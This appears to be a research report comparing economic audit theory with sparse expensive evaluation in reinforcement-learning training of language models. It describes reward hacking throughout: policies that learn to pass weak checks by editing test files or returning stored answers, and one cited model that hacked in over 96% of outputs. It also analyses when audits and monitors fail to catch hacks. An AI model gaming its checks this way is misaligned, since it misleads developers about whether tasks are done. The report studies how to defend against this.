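# Does optimal audit theory apply to sparse, expensive evaluation in AI training?

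## Expensive evaluation and how a policy learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI model generates outputs, a program or a person gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. The method is now common for training language models in mathematics and programming, where software can do the scoring.

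Scoring by software costs little but is sometimes wrong. Careful evaluation is more reliable, but developers can afford it for only a fraction of what a policy produces in training. Tax authorities can't audit everyone either, and economists have worked out when they should pick cases at random, when they should inspect everyone on one side of a cutoff, and how large the penalty must be. This theory assumes that people weigh the gain from cheating against the chance of getting caught. A policy in training changes through gradient updates, which are small numerical adjustments computed from its rewards. The question is which results of audit theory still hold for such a policy, and which depend on an assumption about human choice that training does not satisfy.

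### Why careful evaluation is scarce

Programming is the clearest case. A developer asks the policy to write a function and runs it against a few unit tests, each of which checks the function's output for one input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a public set of small Python problems, has 3.1 such tests per problem on average, while an extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. A function that works on three inputs but breaks on an empty list can pass the short suite and fail the long one.

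The short suite is a cheap check, meaning an evaluation that developers run on every output (papers often call it a "weak verifier"). The long suite, or an expert who reads the code, is an expensive evaluation (a "strong verifier"). Auditing an output means applying the expensive evaluation to it. A hack is an output that passes the cheap check but does not do the task as intended, whether or not the failure is deliberate. Examples include a sloppy function that happens to pass three tests and a function that looks for the test inputs and returns stored answers.

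Both kinds get into real training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train an open coding agent. Each solution differed in text from its reference fix, and Rajan ran the two side by side. On a case that the task description covered, 19.4% of the solutions behaved differently from the reference. A language model then reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, including one that left a login endpoint without its HTTPS check. The 6.9% is a rough estimate, because no person labelled these cases and a second model's review gave a higher figure.

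Running a hundred tests on a ten-line function takes almost no compute, and if all training looked like MBPP there would be little need to ration evaluation. Larger software is harder to test. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) describes the sandboxes that run such tests as heavy and fragile, and data with high-coverage tests as rare. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats reliable unit tests as necessary for training and hard to collect at scale. More labour can produce better tests. Rajan cites the maintainers of one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, who spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about half an hour for each task in the set. That work is done once per task, whereas expert review of outputs recurs at every training step. A small academic run with 40 steps and 256 outputs per step produces 10,240 outputs,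 and at half an hour each, an expert would need more than 5,000 hours to read them.

The shortage is older than language-model training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called it the problem of scalable oversight. Its example was a cleaning robot whose true objective was how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but whose practical training signal was whether any dirt was visible. The paper proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small share of episodes, chosen either at random or by the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". It had people compare short clips of behaviour, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and trained a second model on the comparisons to predict reward everywhere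 else. That method uses human judgments to build a better automatic check, whereas an audit scheme of the kind considered here leaves the existing check unchanged and overrides its verdict on the audited outputs.

### From reward to update

The training program repeatedly draws prompts, samples outputs from the policy, scores each output, and adjusts the policy's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output probabilities). Each adjustment aims to make outputs that scored above a baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

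The rule behind the adjustment is the policy gradient. Write x for a prompt, y for an output, r(x, y) for its reward, and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces y when given x. The goal J is the expected reward, the average of r over prompts and sampled outputs. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest, is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

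Training estimates the gradient of expected reward by taking the direction that would make each sampled output more probable, multiplying it by that output's reward, and averaging the results. For one prompt, expected reward is the sum over all outputs of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over the policy's own outputs, which sampling can estimate. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so an incorrect score of 1 has exactly the same effect as a correct score of 1.

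Probabilities add up to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's outputs. It follows that one can subtract from the reward any baseline m that does not depend on the particular output without changing the expected update:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − m) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The difference r − m is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers an output's probability, and its size determines how strongly. A good baseline makes the update estimated from a finite sample much less noisy.

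Older methods trained a second network to supply the baseline, which is costly for a language model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in most of the experiments discussed below, does without one. It samples a group of K outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own mean reward as the baseline. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set it out, output i receives the advantage

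A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every output passes or nearly every output fails. Rewards on those prompts hardly vary, so the divisor is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group of eight outputs that splits seven to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so division triples the advantages. In an even split it is 0.5, so division doubles them. Liu and colleagues call the version without the division Dr. GRPO, and its advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving an output's own reward out of that mean only multiplies every advantage by K/(K − 1), where K is the group size, so including it is harmless. Both versions are in use,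 and the choice between them matters for audits.

Either way, an advantage is relative. If all eight outputs pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether the outputs are correct answers or copies of one hack. Training code limits how far a single update can go and may take several updates per batch, so the formulas describe the first small step away from the policy that produced the samples.

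### When training makes hacks more frequent

The following example applies throughout. The policy receives a reward of 1 for passing the cheap check and 0 for failing it. On each task, it either makes an honest attempt or uses a hack. A hack always passes, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and has solved the task whenever it passes.

Suppose 10% of outputs are hacks. Mean reward is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Hacks and honest attempts that pass both have an advantage of +0.54, and honest attempts that fail have an advantage of −0.46, so honest attempts average −0.06. More generally, if a share h of outputs are hacks, mean reward is 0.4 + 0.6h, the advantage of a hack is 0.6(1 − h), and the average advantage of an honest attempt is −0.6h. As long as the policy produces both, the expected update moves probability from honest attempts to hacks. As h rises from 10% to 90%, mean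 reward rises from 0.46 to 0.94, but the share of outputs that solve the task falls from 36% to 4%.

Training makes hacks more frequent because they are rewarded. This report calls that process reward hacking and a single bad output a hack, though some papers use "reward hacking" for the output itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a general condition: correct outputs become rarer while reward rises whenever the shift of passing outputs towards hacks loses more correct outputs than the higher pass rate adds. The paper's training objective contains only the probability of passing, so it does not distinguish correct outputs that pass from hacks.

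If the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of hacking, the push on that parameter is 0.6 × h(1 − h). The push is zero at h = 0, because training cannot reinforce an output that the policy never produces, and it stays weak while hacks are rare. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that partly fit this. In its environment, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that holds the target or the file that holds the test. Six of eight off-the-shelf models trained there with GRPO got better at the arithmetic and did not take up the hack. The researchers then trained models on worked examples, about 1.2% of which were hacks, before reinforcement learning. With this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was hacking in over 96% of its outputs by the end of reinforcement learning. Llama3.1-8B, prepared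 the same way, stayed near zero, which the toy example does not explain.

The example also assumes a fixed honest success rate of 40%, but training normally raises it. A hack's average advantage over an honest attempt is one minus that rate, so if the policy gets good at the task quickly enough, hacking may add little extra reward.

A leaky check, then, does not guarantee reward hacking, and Zhang has the best evidence that it may do little harm. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with the short MBPP test suite as reward, and again with the long one. About half of the rewarded outputs that failed the long suite were truly wrong code (the rest were artefacts of the tests), but the share of wrong programs did not grow, and the two versions finished 0.20 percentage points apart on problems held out from training. The wrong programs mostly contained ordinary mistakes that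 varied from task to task and that the model already made before this training. Overwriting the target in Countdown-Code, by contrast, works on every problem. This probably explains the difference, because a trick that transfers across prompts collects reward on all of them, unlike a scattered bug. The running example models the transferable trick, and Zhang limits his claims to small models and short runs.

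Developers treat reward hacking as a current problem. When the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed people about training environments, interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key criterion of quality.

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run is not enough to catch hacks, so it cannot replace expensive evaluation on its own. The record includes everything the run generates, such as prompts, outputs, pass or fail verdicts, probabilities, and gradients. Because correctness plays no part in generating it, the record would be identical whether every passing output were correct or some were hacks. No monitor confined to the record can therefore separate the two cases, and no correction computed from it can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct outputs. The theorem assumes that the monitor has no outside knowledge of what the task was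 for. A person who reads an output and sees that it overwrites the test file is using that knowledge, but such reading is itself a form of evaluation from outside the record.

### The two choices in an audit scheme

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the design of an audit scheme into selection, which determines which outputs to audit, and correction, which determines the reward a caught hack receives instead of 1. A scheme might select outputs at random, each with a known audit probability p, audit everything on one side of a threshold, or start with the prompts where a hack gains most. The reward given to a caught hack is called the correction value, c. Unaudited outputs and audited outputs that prove correct keep the reward from the cheap check. For GRPO without the division, Li and colleagues prove that the expected update on a given batch depends on the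 scheme only through each hack's audit probability and correction value, and that everything else about the scheme affects only the noise.

Two correction values recur. With c = 0 a caught hack earns what a failure earns. With c = −1 it falls as far below failure as passing stands above it, and this is the reflected penalty. Advantages are relative, so either correction also moves the rest of the group. Take eight outputs for one prompt: one hack, three honest attempts that pass, and four that fail. Without the division, their advantages are:

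| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Each honest pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Caught, c = 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Caught, c = −1 | −1.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Li and colleagues audit only outputs that pass the cheap check, which assumes that the check never fails a correct answer, but real checks do. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Auditing only passing outputs leaves such errors uncorrected.

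The training experiments also simplify the problem by making evaluation scarce by design. Li and colleagues run the strong verifier on every output to count hacks, but use only a limited share of its verdicts in training. They can do this because the verifier takes few resources to run in both of their environments. They also assume that this verifier, which stands in for expensive evaluation, is right.

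## What audit theory proves, and on what premises

Economists model an audit as a game between a principal, who wants accurate reports or the payments that depend on them, and an agent, who has private information and may misreport it. The principal is usually a tax authority and the agent a taxpayer. In AI training, the developer would be the principal and the policy the agent.

### Trading audits for penalties

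Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes. If Y is the offender's income with the offence, f the money value of the punishment and p the probability of conviction, then

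EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Consider first a risk-neutral person, for whom only the average amount of money matters. Crime brings in Y − pf on average. If g is the gain from cheating over behaving honestly, cheating does not pay when

p × f > g

With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $1,000, any audit probability above 10% deters the offense. If the penalty is $10,000, any probability above 1% does. The penalty f is everything an offender loses on conviction, including any confiscated gain.

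Only the product of p and f matters to this person, but society must pay for more police and courts to raise p, while a higher fine just transfers more money. Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, society loses least when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is correspondingly large.

Risk aversion strengthens the argument. Suppose someone has $10,000, can gain $100 by cheating, and has a utility equal to the square root of their wealth. Honesty gives a utility of 100. Cheating gives 99.99 if the fine is $1,000 and the audit probability is 10%, and 99.59 if the fine is $10,000 and the probability is 1%. Average wealth is $10,000 in all three cases, but the rare, heavy fine deters more. The order reverses for people who like risk, and Becker thought many offenders do. He cited estimates for seven felonies across US states in which offences usually responded more to the probability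 of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his model, that implies offenders prefer risk, and the best policy then combines a moderate probability of conviction with a moderate punishment.

Taken literally, the risk-neutral result leads to absurd penalties. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article on the university's tax evasion research, says early studies in Becker's style had to conclude that an efficient tax system would torture and hang cheats. The Caltech economists instead capped the penalty, so that taxes and fines together could not exceed a taxpayer's income. A cap sets a minimum audit probability, because a cheat who can lose at most F is deterred only if p is at least g/F. A similar inequality can apply to an AI policy in training, even if the policy does not weigh risks, because gradient updates follow average reward.

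### Cutoff rules and bunching

Becker's p does not depend on anything the offender reports. A tax authority reads the return before deciding whether to audit it, so it can audit some reports more often than others.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out the basic model. One party, say a firm, has a random income that only it observes. An investor can verify the exact figure at a cost. The two agree in advance which incomes will be verified and what the firm will pay in each case. Without verification, the payment has to be constant, because otherwise the firm would always claim the unverified income with the smallest payment. With verification, the payment plus the verification cost has to be less than that constant, or the firm would never ask to be verified. Townsend proved, under some conditions on costs and preferences,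 that the best such contract verifies all incomes below some level and none above it. This is a debt contract, in which the firm either pays a fixed sum or defaults and has its income verified.

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, studied the same kind of rule for taxes, a cutoff under which the authority audits everyone who reports income below a threshold and nobody who reports more.

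An example shows how people respond to such a rule. A 25% tax applies to 100 taxpayers, 20 each with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. If everyone reported honestly, the tax would raise $1.5 million. Suppose for the moment that evaders who get caught pay the missing tax but no fine. The authority announces that it will audit every report below $60,000.

A person with $100,000 can report $60,000, pay $15,000 instead of $25,000, and face no audit. Reporting more would only raise the tax, and reporting less would trigger an audit that recovers the full $25,000. People with $80,000 have the same incentive, so both groups report exactly $60,000, as do those who really earn that much. Economists call this bunching. People with $20,000 or $40,000 report truthfully because they are certain to be audited and would gain nothing by lying. The authority collects $1.2 million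 in tax, and its 40 audits find no underreporting.

If the authority spread the same 40 audits at random over all 100 returns, a taxpayer who underreported would face only a 40% risk of having to pay what they already owed. That risk would deter no one, so everyone would report zero and the authority would collect $600,000 on average.

Reinganum and Wilde proved that, in their model, random audits that ignore the report never do better than cutoff rules. With lump-sum taxes and fines, cutoff rules are also the cheapest way to get truthful reports. The ranking carries over to proportional taxes, and they found that the two tax systems have equivalent consequences. The example shows why, since everyone with $60,000 or more pays the same $15,000.

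Audit results under a cutoff rule are a poor measure of how much cheating there is. In the example, all 40 audited reports are true, while 40 of the 60 unaudited reports are false.

### Why random audits can need fewer inspections

Townsend also showed that his result depends on restricting the contract to verify either for certain or not at all. If a firm caught falsely claiming a low income loses everything, certain verification deters lying far more strongly than necessary. The parties can verify with a slightly lower probability and save part of the verification cost without making the lie worthwhile. Townsend wrote that this limits the force of his results for deterministic verification.

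The tax example works the same way if evaders who get caught pay the missing tax plus an equal fine. Evading $1 of tax then costs $2 with probability p, so lying does not pay if p is at least one half. At exactly one half, a taxpayer is indifferent, and the example assumes honesty. The authority now needs to audit only half of the reports below $60,000. Everyone reports as before, revenue is still $1.2 million, and the number of audits falls from 40 to 20.

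With this fine, the authority can also get the truth from everyone by auditing half of all returns at random, which takes 50 audits. A deterministic cutoff at $100,000 achieves the same result with 80. Random auditing needs fewer audits than the cutoff here, in contrast to Reinganum and Wilde's result, which depends on their assumptions about taxes and fines. Combining the two by auditing a random half of the reports below $100,000 is better still, since it takes only 40 audits.

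In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) studied how a principal should choose audit probabilities and all payments together. They assumed that both parties are risk-neutral, that incentives are only monetary, and that the agent never receives a net payment. They found that in efficient schemes, as the agent's wealth rises, the payment before an audit rises and the audit probability falls. Audits are random, and an agent whose report proves true gets a rebate.

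The audit probability can fall as reported income rises because a higher report leaves less tax to evade. Suppose the tax stays at 25% but the authority takes a liar's whole income. Someone with $100,000 has the most to gain from reporting $20,000. They would pay $5,000 instead of $25,000, but lose another $95,000 if audited. The audit probability for that report must therefore be at least 20/95, or 21%. The same calculation gives 17% for a report of $40,000, 12% for $60,000, 6% for $80,000 and zero for $100,000. Auditing every report that matches nobody's income adds no cost, because no honest person files one. On average, 11 audits now keep all 100 taxpayers honest.

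| Penalty for evaders who get caught | Audit rule | Expected audits | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tax only | 40 returns drawn by lot | 40 | $0.6 million |
| Missing tax only | Every report below $60,000 | 40 | $1.2 million |
| Missing tax plus an equal fine | Half of reports below $60,000 | 20 | $1.2 million |
| Missing tax plus an equal fine | Every report below $100,000 | 80 | $1.5 million |
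| Missing tax plus an equal fine | Half of all returns | 50 | $1.5 million |
| Missing tax plus an equal fine | Half of reports below $100,000 | 40 | $1.5 million |
| Entire income | Rates falling from 21% to zero | 11 | $1.5 million |

In the last row, most of the reduction in audits comes from the heavier penalty, as Becker's inequality predicts. The cutoff and the randomness also reduce audits, but neither could reduce them this much with a fine equal to the evaded tax.

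Rebates slightly reduce the audit probability needed to deter lying. Suppose that people who report $40,000 pay $11,765 in advance and get it all back if an audit confirms the report. At an audit probability of 15%, an honest person still pays $10,000 on average. Someone with $100,000 who reports $40,000 pays the higher advance if there is no audit and never gets the rebate, so a 15% audit probability is enough to deter this lie, compared with 16.7% without rebates. The Caltech article reports that Border did not expect rebates to become law, because it might be unfair for a government to choose at random which honest people get money back.

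Under such schemes, risk aversion makes lying less attractive, which permits fewer audits, but it also makes the rebate less valuable to honest people, because their tax has become a lottery. Random auditing does not require a particular attitude to risk, since Townsend's firm is risk-averse and Border and Sobel's agent is risk-neutral. However, the audit probability settles at a definite positive value only if penalties are limited. Townsend notes that if the agent's utility has no lower bound, the principal can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but not to zero itself, because the threat would disappear. The question also arises outside taxation, as the title of Mookherjee and Png (1989), *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, indicates.

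Economists are still refining these results. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) narrows the set of schemes that Border and Sobel's principal needs to consider, and the smaller set still contains an optimal one. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a good among several agents but can audit only a fixed number of them. Every agent wants as much of the good as possible. The optimal mechanism again combines a cutoff with random audits, and also distorts the amounts that agents receive to keep them honest.

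### The temptation to stop auditing

In the original cutoff example, the authority pays for 40 audits and recovers nothing. According to the Caltech article, the audits fall only on people who had no incentive to lie, yet the authority has to carry them out to keep richer taxpayers from underreporting their income. Once the returns have arrived, the audits can no longer affect what taxpayers reported that year, so the authority would save money by skipping them. But if taxpayers expect it to do so, the threat of an audit won't deter them from underreporting. The results described so far all assume commitment, meaning that the auditor can bind itself to a rule in advance and follow it even when doing so is no longer in its interest.

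Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde later dropped this assumption in a model that the Caltech article describes. Taxpayers in the model have either a high or a low income. Some are always honest, and the rest lie when it pays. The authority audits only when it expects the audit to bring in more money than it costs.

Suppose an audit costs $2,000 and catching an evader brings in $20,000. Auditing low reports is worthwhile only if more than 10% of them are false. The authority stops auditing if fewer are false, which makes lying attractive, and audits every low report if more are false, which stops the lying. In equilibrium, exactly 10% of low reports are false, and the authority audits just often enough to make a potential liar indifferent between lying and reporting honestly. Some cheating therefore persists when the authority cannot commit to an audit policy in advance, because audits would not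 pay if cheating disappeared.

In the model, if more taxpayers become willing to lie, the number of audits and the number of lies stay the same, because each of these taxpayers lies less often. The model assumes that the authority will do whatever maximises its net revenue, which is a strong assumption about a public agency.

An auditor that is itself a trained model has the same problem. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to two models that train together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to send for a closer check. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for every audit, and pays an extra cost when the answer turns out to be good. At the point where neither model gains by changing its behaviour,

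share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + extra cost)

With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and no extra cost, 90% of answers are good at the balance point. A harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate there but leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the two models do not generally converge to the balance point during training, so the researchers adjust the rewards as training proceeds. The difficulty comes from rewarding the auditor for what it catches, and would not arise if the developer fixed the audit rate.

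### Agents who choose the worst equilibrium

Even when an auditor commits to a rule, that rule may allow both honest and dishonest equilibria. An equilibrium is a pattern of reports in which nobody gains by changing their own report. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (April 2026), Das, Yu and Zhang assume that a large population of agents always settles on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

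One motivating case is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot verify every application. In the model, each agent has a true type and claims a type, and higher claims bring higher payments. The principal commits to an audit probability for each claim. The penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment, so nobody lies if an audit is certain.

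Das and colleagues prove that behaviour again splits at a threshold. An agent who lies chooses the claim worth most after subtracting the expected penalty, and that net value is the same for every liar. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds this value and lie if it falls short.

Their worked example has two types of agent in equal numbers. An honest low claim yields 1 and a high claim yields 2, but an audit that catches a false high claim reduces the payoff by 4. If the audit probability is p, a low type who lies expects 2 − 4p, so lying is better than honesty when p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, low types are indifferent, and any mixture of honesty and lying is an equilibrium. The worst mixture leaves the principal with a utility of 1/4. If p is slightly above 1/4, everyone is honest and the principal gets almost 15/8. No exact optimum exists, because the principal does better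 as p falls towards 1/4 but can do much worse at 1/4 itself. In practice, an auditor facing such agents should audit at slightly above the break-even rate, since a small shortfall loses most of the principal's utility.

Becker's argument for replacing some audits with larger penalties also holds under the pessimistic assumption. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit probability, keep the same equilibria, and spend less on audits.

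A fixed audit budget fails to deter false claims if it is too small. The threshold is the difference between the two highest payments divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest, which is 1/4 in the example. If the principal can audit no more than that fraction of the population, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium, however the principal distributes the audits. The principal then does best by spending the whole budget on the highest claims.

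A principal could also set the audit probabilities after the claims arrive, for example by auditing more when suspiciously many people claim the top payment. Das and colleagues call such audits adaptive, and prove that the principal gains nothing from them if penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments. For example, if one claim pays twice as much as another, its penalty may be at most twice as large. A penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee always meets this condition.

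This is because agents respond only to the audit probabilities they face, so adapting cannot produce kinds of behaviour that no fixed rule could. It can only eliminate bad equilibria, for instance by threatening to audit everyone if the claims depart from a target pattern. Under the condition on penalties, the worst equilibrium of the best fixed rule is already as good as the best equilibrium of any fixed rule, up to an arbitrarily small margin, so eliminating bad equilibria cannot improve the outcome by more than that margin. This argument does not hold when the condition fails.

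The theorem also assumes a population so large that no single agent affects the overall distribution of claims. Training does not obviously meet this assumption, because one policy generates every output and a single update can shift them all. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive audits in training.

### The premises

Whether these results hold for a policy in training depends on six premises.

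1. The audited party knows the rule. Taxpayers in the example bunch at $60,000 because the authority announced that number. Becker's offender needs at least an estimate of p. Real authorities do not always oblige: according to the Caltech article, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) kept the formula that selected many of its audits secret.

2. The audited party responds optimally. Taxpayers move straight to the best available report, even if they have never filed one like it, and the agents of Das and colleagues also coordinate on the equilibrium that hurts the principal most. A policy changes gradually, and only through outputs it already samples.

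3. Penalties are bounded. Without a bound, Becker's risk-neutral result and Townsend's argument about unbounded utility both push the audit probability towards zero. With a bound, there is a minimum probability below which cheating pays. A developer can choose almost any correction value, so the bound in training has to come from elsewhere, such as the noise that large penalties add to updates.

4. The auditor can commit. Cutoff rules need this most, because under them the audits may never catch anyone. A developer can write an audit rate into the training code, but someone still has to keep paying for evaluations that find nothing.

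5. An audit reveals the truth. Townsend assumes verification without error. The Caltech article objects that tax law has too many grey areas for an audit to settle every case. Errors matter more as penalties grow, since an auditor who sometimes condemns honest reports then imposes the large penalty on honest people too.

6. Audited cases represent unaudited ones. Deterrence itself does not require this, because taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit and not to its findings. An auditor who wants to learn from the findings does require it. The Caltech article describes how the IRS ran 50,000 completely random audits every two or three years and used the results to build the formula that selected other returns. Audits under a cutoff rule could not have served that purpose, because they contain no information about reports above the cutoff.

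## Choosing to comply and being trained to comply

A policy in training can't see the audit rule unless someone puts it in the prompt, and it doesn't compute a best response to it. In the simplest case, Becker's condition for deterrence still holds, because the average update depends on the same quantities that the offender weighs in Becker's model.

### Becker's condition as the sign of an update

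In the running example, let q be the probability that the policy hacks (the share h used earlier), and suppose that training can change only one parameter, θ, the log-odds of hacking. If R_hack and R_honest are the average rewards of a hack and of an honest attempt, expected reward is

J = q · R_hack + (1 − q) · R_honest

A small increase in θ raises q at the rate q(1 − q), so

dJ/dθ = q(1 − q) · (R_hack − R_honest)

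The factor q(1 − q) affects only the speed of the change. Whether hacking grows or shrinks depends on which kind of output receives more reward on average.

Audits change only the reward for hacks. An honest attempt still averages 0.4, because an audit of a correct output confirms its reward. A hack earns 1 if it escapes the audit and c if it doesn't, which averages 1 − p(1 − c). Therefore

R_hack − R_honest = 0.6 − p(1 − c)

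and hacking shrinks exactly when p(1 − c) exceeds 0.6. If a caught hack earns the same as a failure (c = 0), p must exceed 0.6. The reflected penalty (c = −1) lowers the threshold to 0.3, and c = −5 lowers it to 0.1.

This is Becker's p × f > g, with a penalty of 1 − c and a gain of 0.6. In his essay, Becker uses the inequality to describe a person's calculation, whereas here it gives the sign of an average update. Attitudes to risk therefore don't affect the result, although rare large penalties make individual updates noisier.

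The gain from hacking equals one minus the honest success rate, so the threshold differs between tasks and changes during training. If the policy learns to solve 80% of tasks honestly, the gain is 0.2 and the reflected penalty works at any p above 0.1. On a task the policy never solves, the gain is 1, and with c = 0 even a full audit only makes a hack equal to an honest failure, so nothing pushes hacking down.

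Imperfect audits raise the threshold. Suppose an audit flags 90% of the hacks it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The condition becomes p(1 − c)(0.9 − 0.4 × 0.05) > 0.6. With the reflected penalty, the minimum p rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar condition for a judge that makes errors.

### Where training departs from choice

The gradient depends on the rewards that outputs received, not on any announced audit rule. A developer who publishes a 30% audit rate and then audits nothing gets the same updates as one who never mentioned audits, and secret audits work as well as public ones. An announcement in the prompt could still change outputs, as any prompt text can, particularly in models that reason about being tested. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 trials with two language models, in which incentive framing in the prompt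 had no detectable effect on verified success. This is weak evidence about audits because the trials measured success rather than cheating, and a sample of that size could miss a modest effect.

Training also corrects only what the policy samples, so audits can't deter a hack the policy has not yet produced. Audits help if they are still running when the hack first appears. If p(1 − c) exceeds the gain at that point, the average update makes the hack rarer from the start.

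The opposite extreme, where almost every output is a hack, is also a problem. If 99% of outputs are hacks, 92% of groups of eight contain only hacks. An audit of such a group separates caught hacks from uncaught ones, but all eight outputs push on θ in the same direction and their advantages sum to zero, so the updates cancel out and the hacking rate doesn't change. Audits that would have kept a policy from hacking may take a very long time to correct one that already hacks almost everywhere.

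The push also weakens as hacking becomes rare. Suppose the developer audits with p = 0.5 and c = −1, so a hack earns 0.4 less on average than an honest attempt, and each step adds the gradient to θ. Hacking falls from 10% to 2.1% in the first 100 steps, to 1.2% after 200 and to 0.8% after 300. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. A taxpayer facing the same odds would stop cheating. The step counts are only illustrative, because language-model training usually uses optimisers that rescale small gradients, which may speed up the late stages.

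Another difference comes from shared parameters. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common and the developer uses p = 0.6 on one and no audits on the other, again with c = −1. If a single θ governs both kinds, the two pushes average to the same value as with p = 0.3 everywhere. If each kind has its own θ, hacking falls on the audited kind and rises on the other. A neural network presumably falls in between, depending on how similarly it processes the two kinds of task. A taxpayer who knows the rule always exploits such a distinction, so partial audits may work better in training than audit theory predicts, at least until the policy learns to tell the tasks apart. The effects of rewarding uncaught hacks also spread across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues cite work in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalised to broader misalignment.

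Finally, audits that find no hacks change no rewards, so the trained policy is the same as it would be without them. In the cutoff example, by contrast, 40 audits found no underreporting but still deterred poorer taxpayers from it. Audits that find no hacks can still help the developer estimate how often the policy hacks. If 300 random audits find none, the hacking rate is probably below 1%.

### What remains of the commitment problem

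Tax audits come too late to affect the returns they examine, but an audit in training affects the policy through the update that follows. The developer therefore has as much reason to audit an output after sampling it as before. The audit works without anyone believing in a threat, and a developer who stops auditing doesn't break a promise that the policy's behavior depended on.

But stopping audits does restore the reward for hacking. The figures below continue the one-parameter example, with p = 0.5 and c = −1 for 300 steps and no audits afterward.

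| Step | Audits | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 10% |
| 300 | End | 0.8% |
| 400 | None | 1.5% |
| 500 | None | 10% |
| 544 | None | 90% |

Hacking stays low for the first 100 steps without audits, which might reassure a developer who wanted to save money. It then rises from 10% to 90% in 44 steps. The audits before step 300 provide no lasting protection if training on the cheap check continues, because they only lower the level from which hacking starts to grow again.

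Once training ends, the parameters are fixed, and the policy keeps its low hacking rate on the same kinds of task without further audits. A developer therefore needs to audit only while updates continue, whereas a tax authority has to audit indefinitely because taxpayers decide again every year whether to comply. The developer may still be tempted to cut evaluations late in a run for budget reasons, since they are expensive and find few hacks by then, but they are the only source of correction if a new hack appears.

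### Guarantees for agents that learn

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) models a principal facing an agent that learns how to respond from experience. The two interact for T rounds. The principal makes no commitment, and the agent chooses its actions based on past results, without knowing the principal's current strategy. The agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by always using the best fixed response to each signal it receives. An agent is "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the principal does.

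Classical audit theory computes values like U*, the principal's payoff when it commits to the best possible rule and the agent responds perfectly. Lin and Chen prove that a principal facing a no-regret agent can get close to U* with one fixed strategy. The shortfall is at most on the order of the square root of the agent's average regret, so an average regret of 0.01 can reduce the principal's payoff by roughly 0.1, ignoring constants. The shortfall can be larger than the regret because the agent may make choices that barely reduce its own payoff but greatly reduce the principal's.

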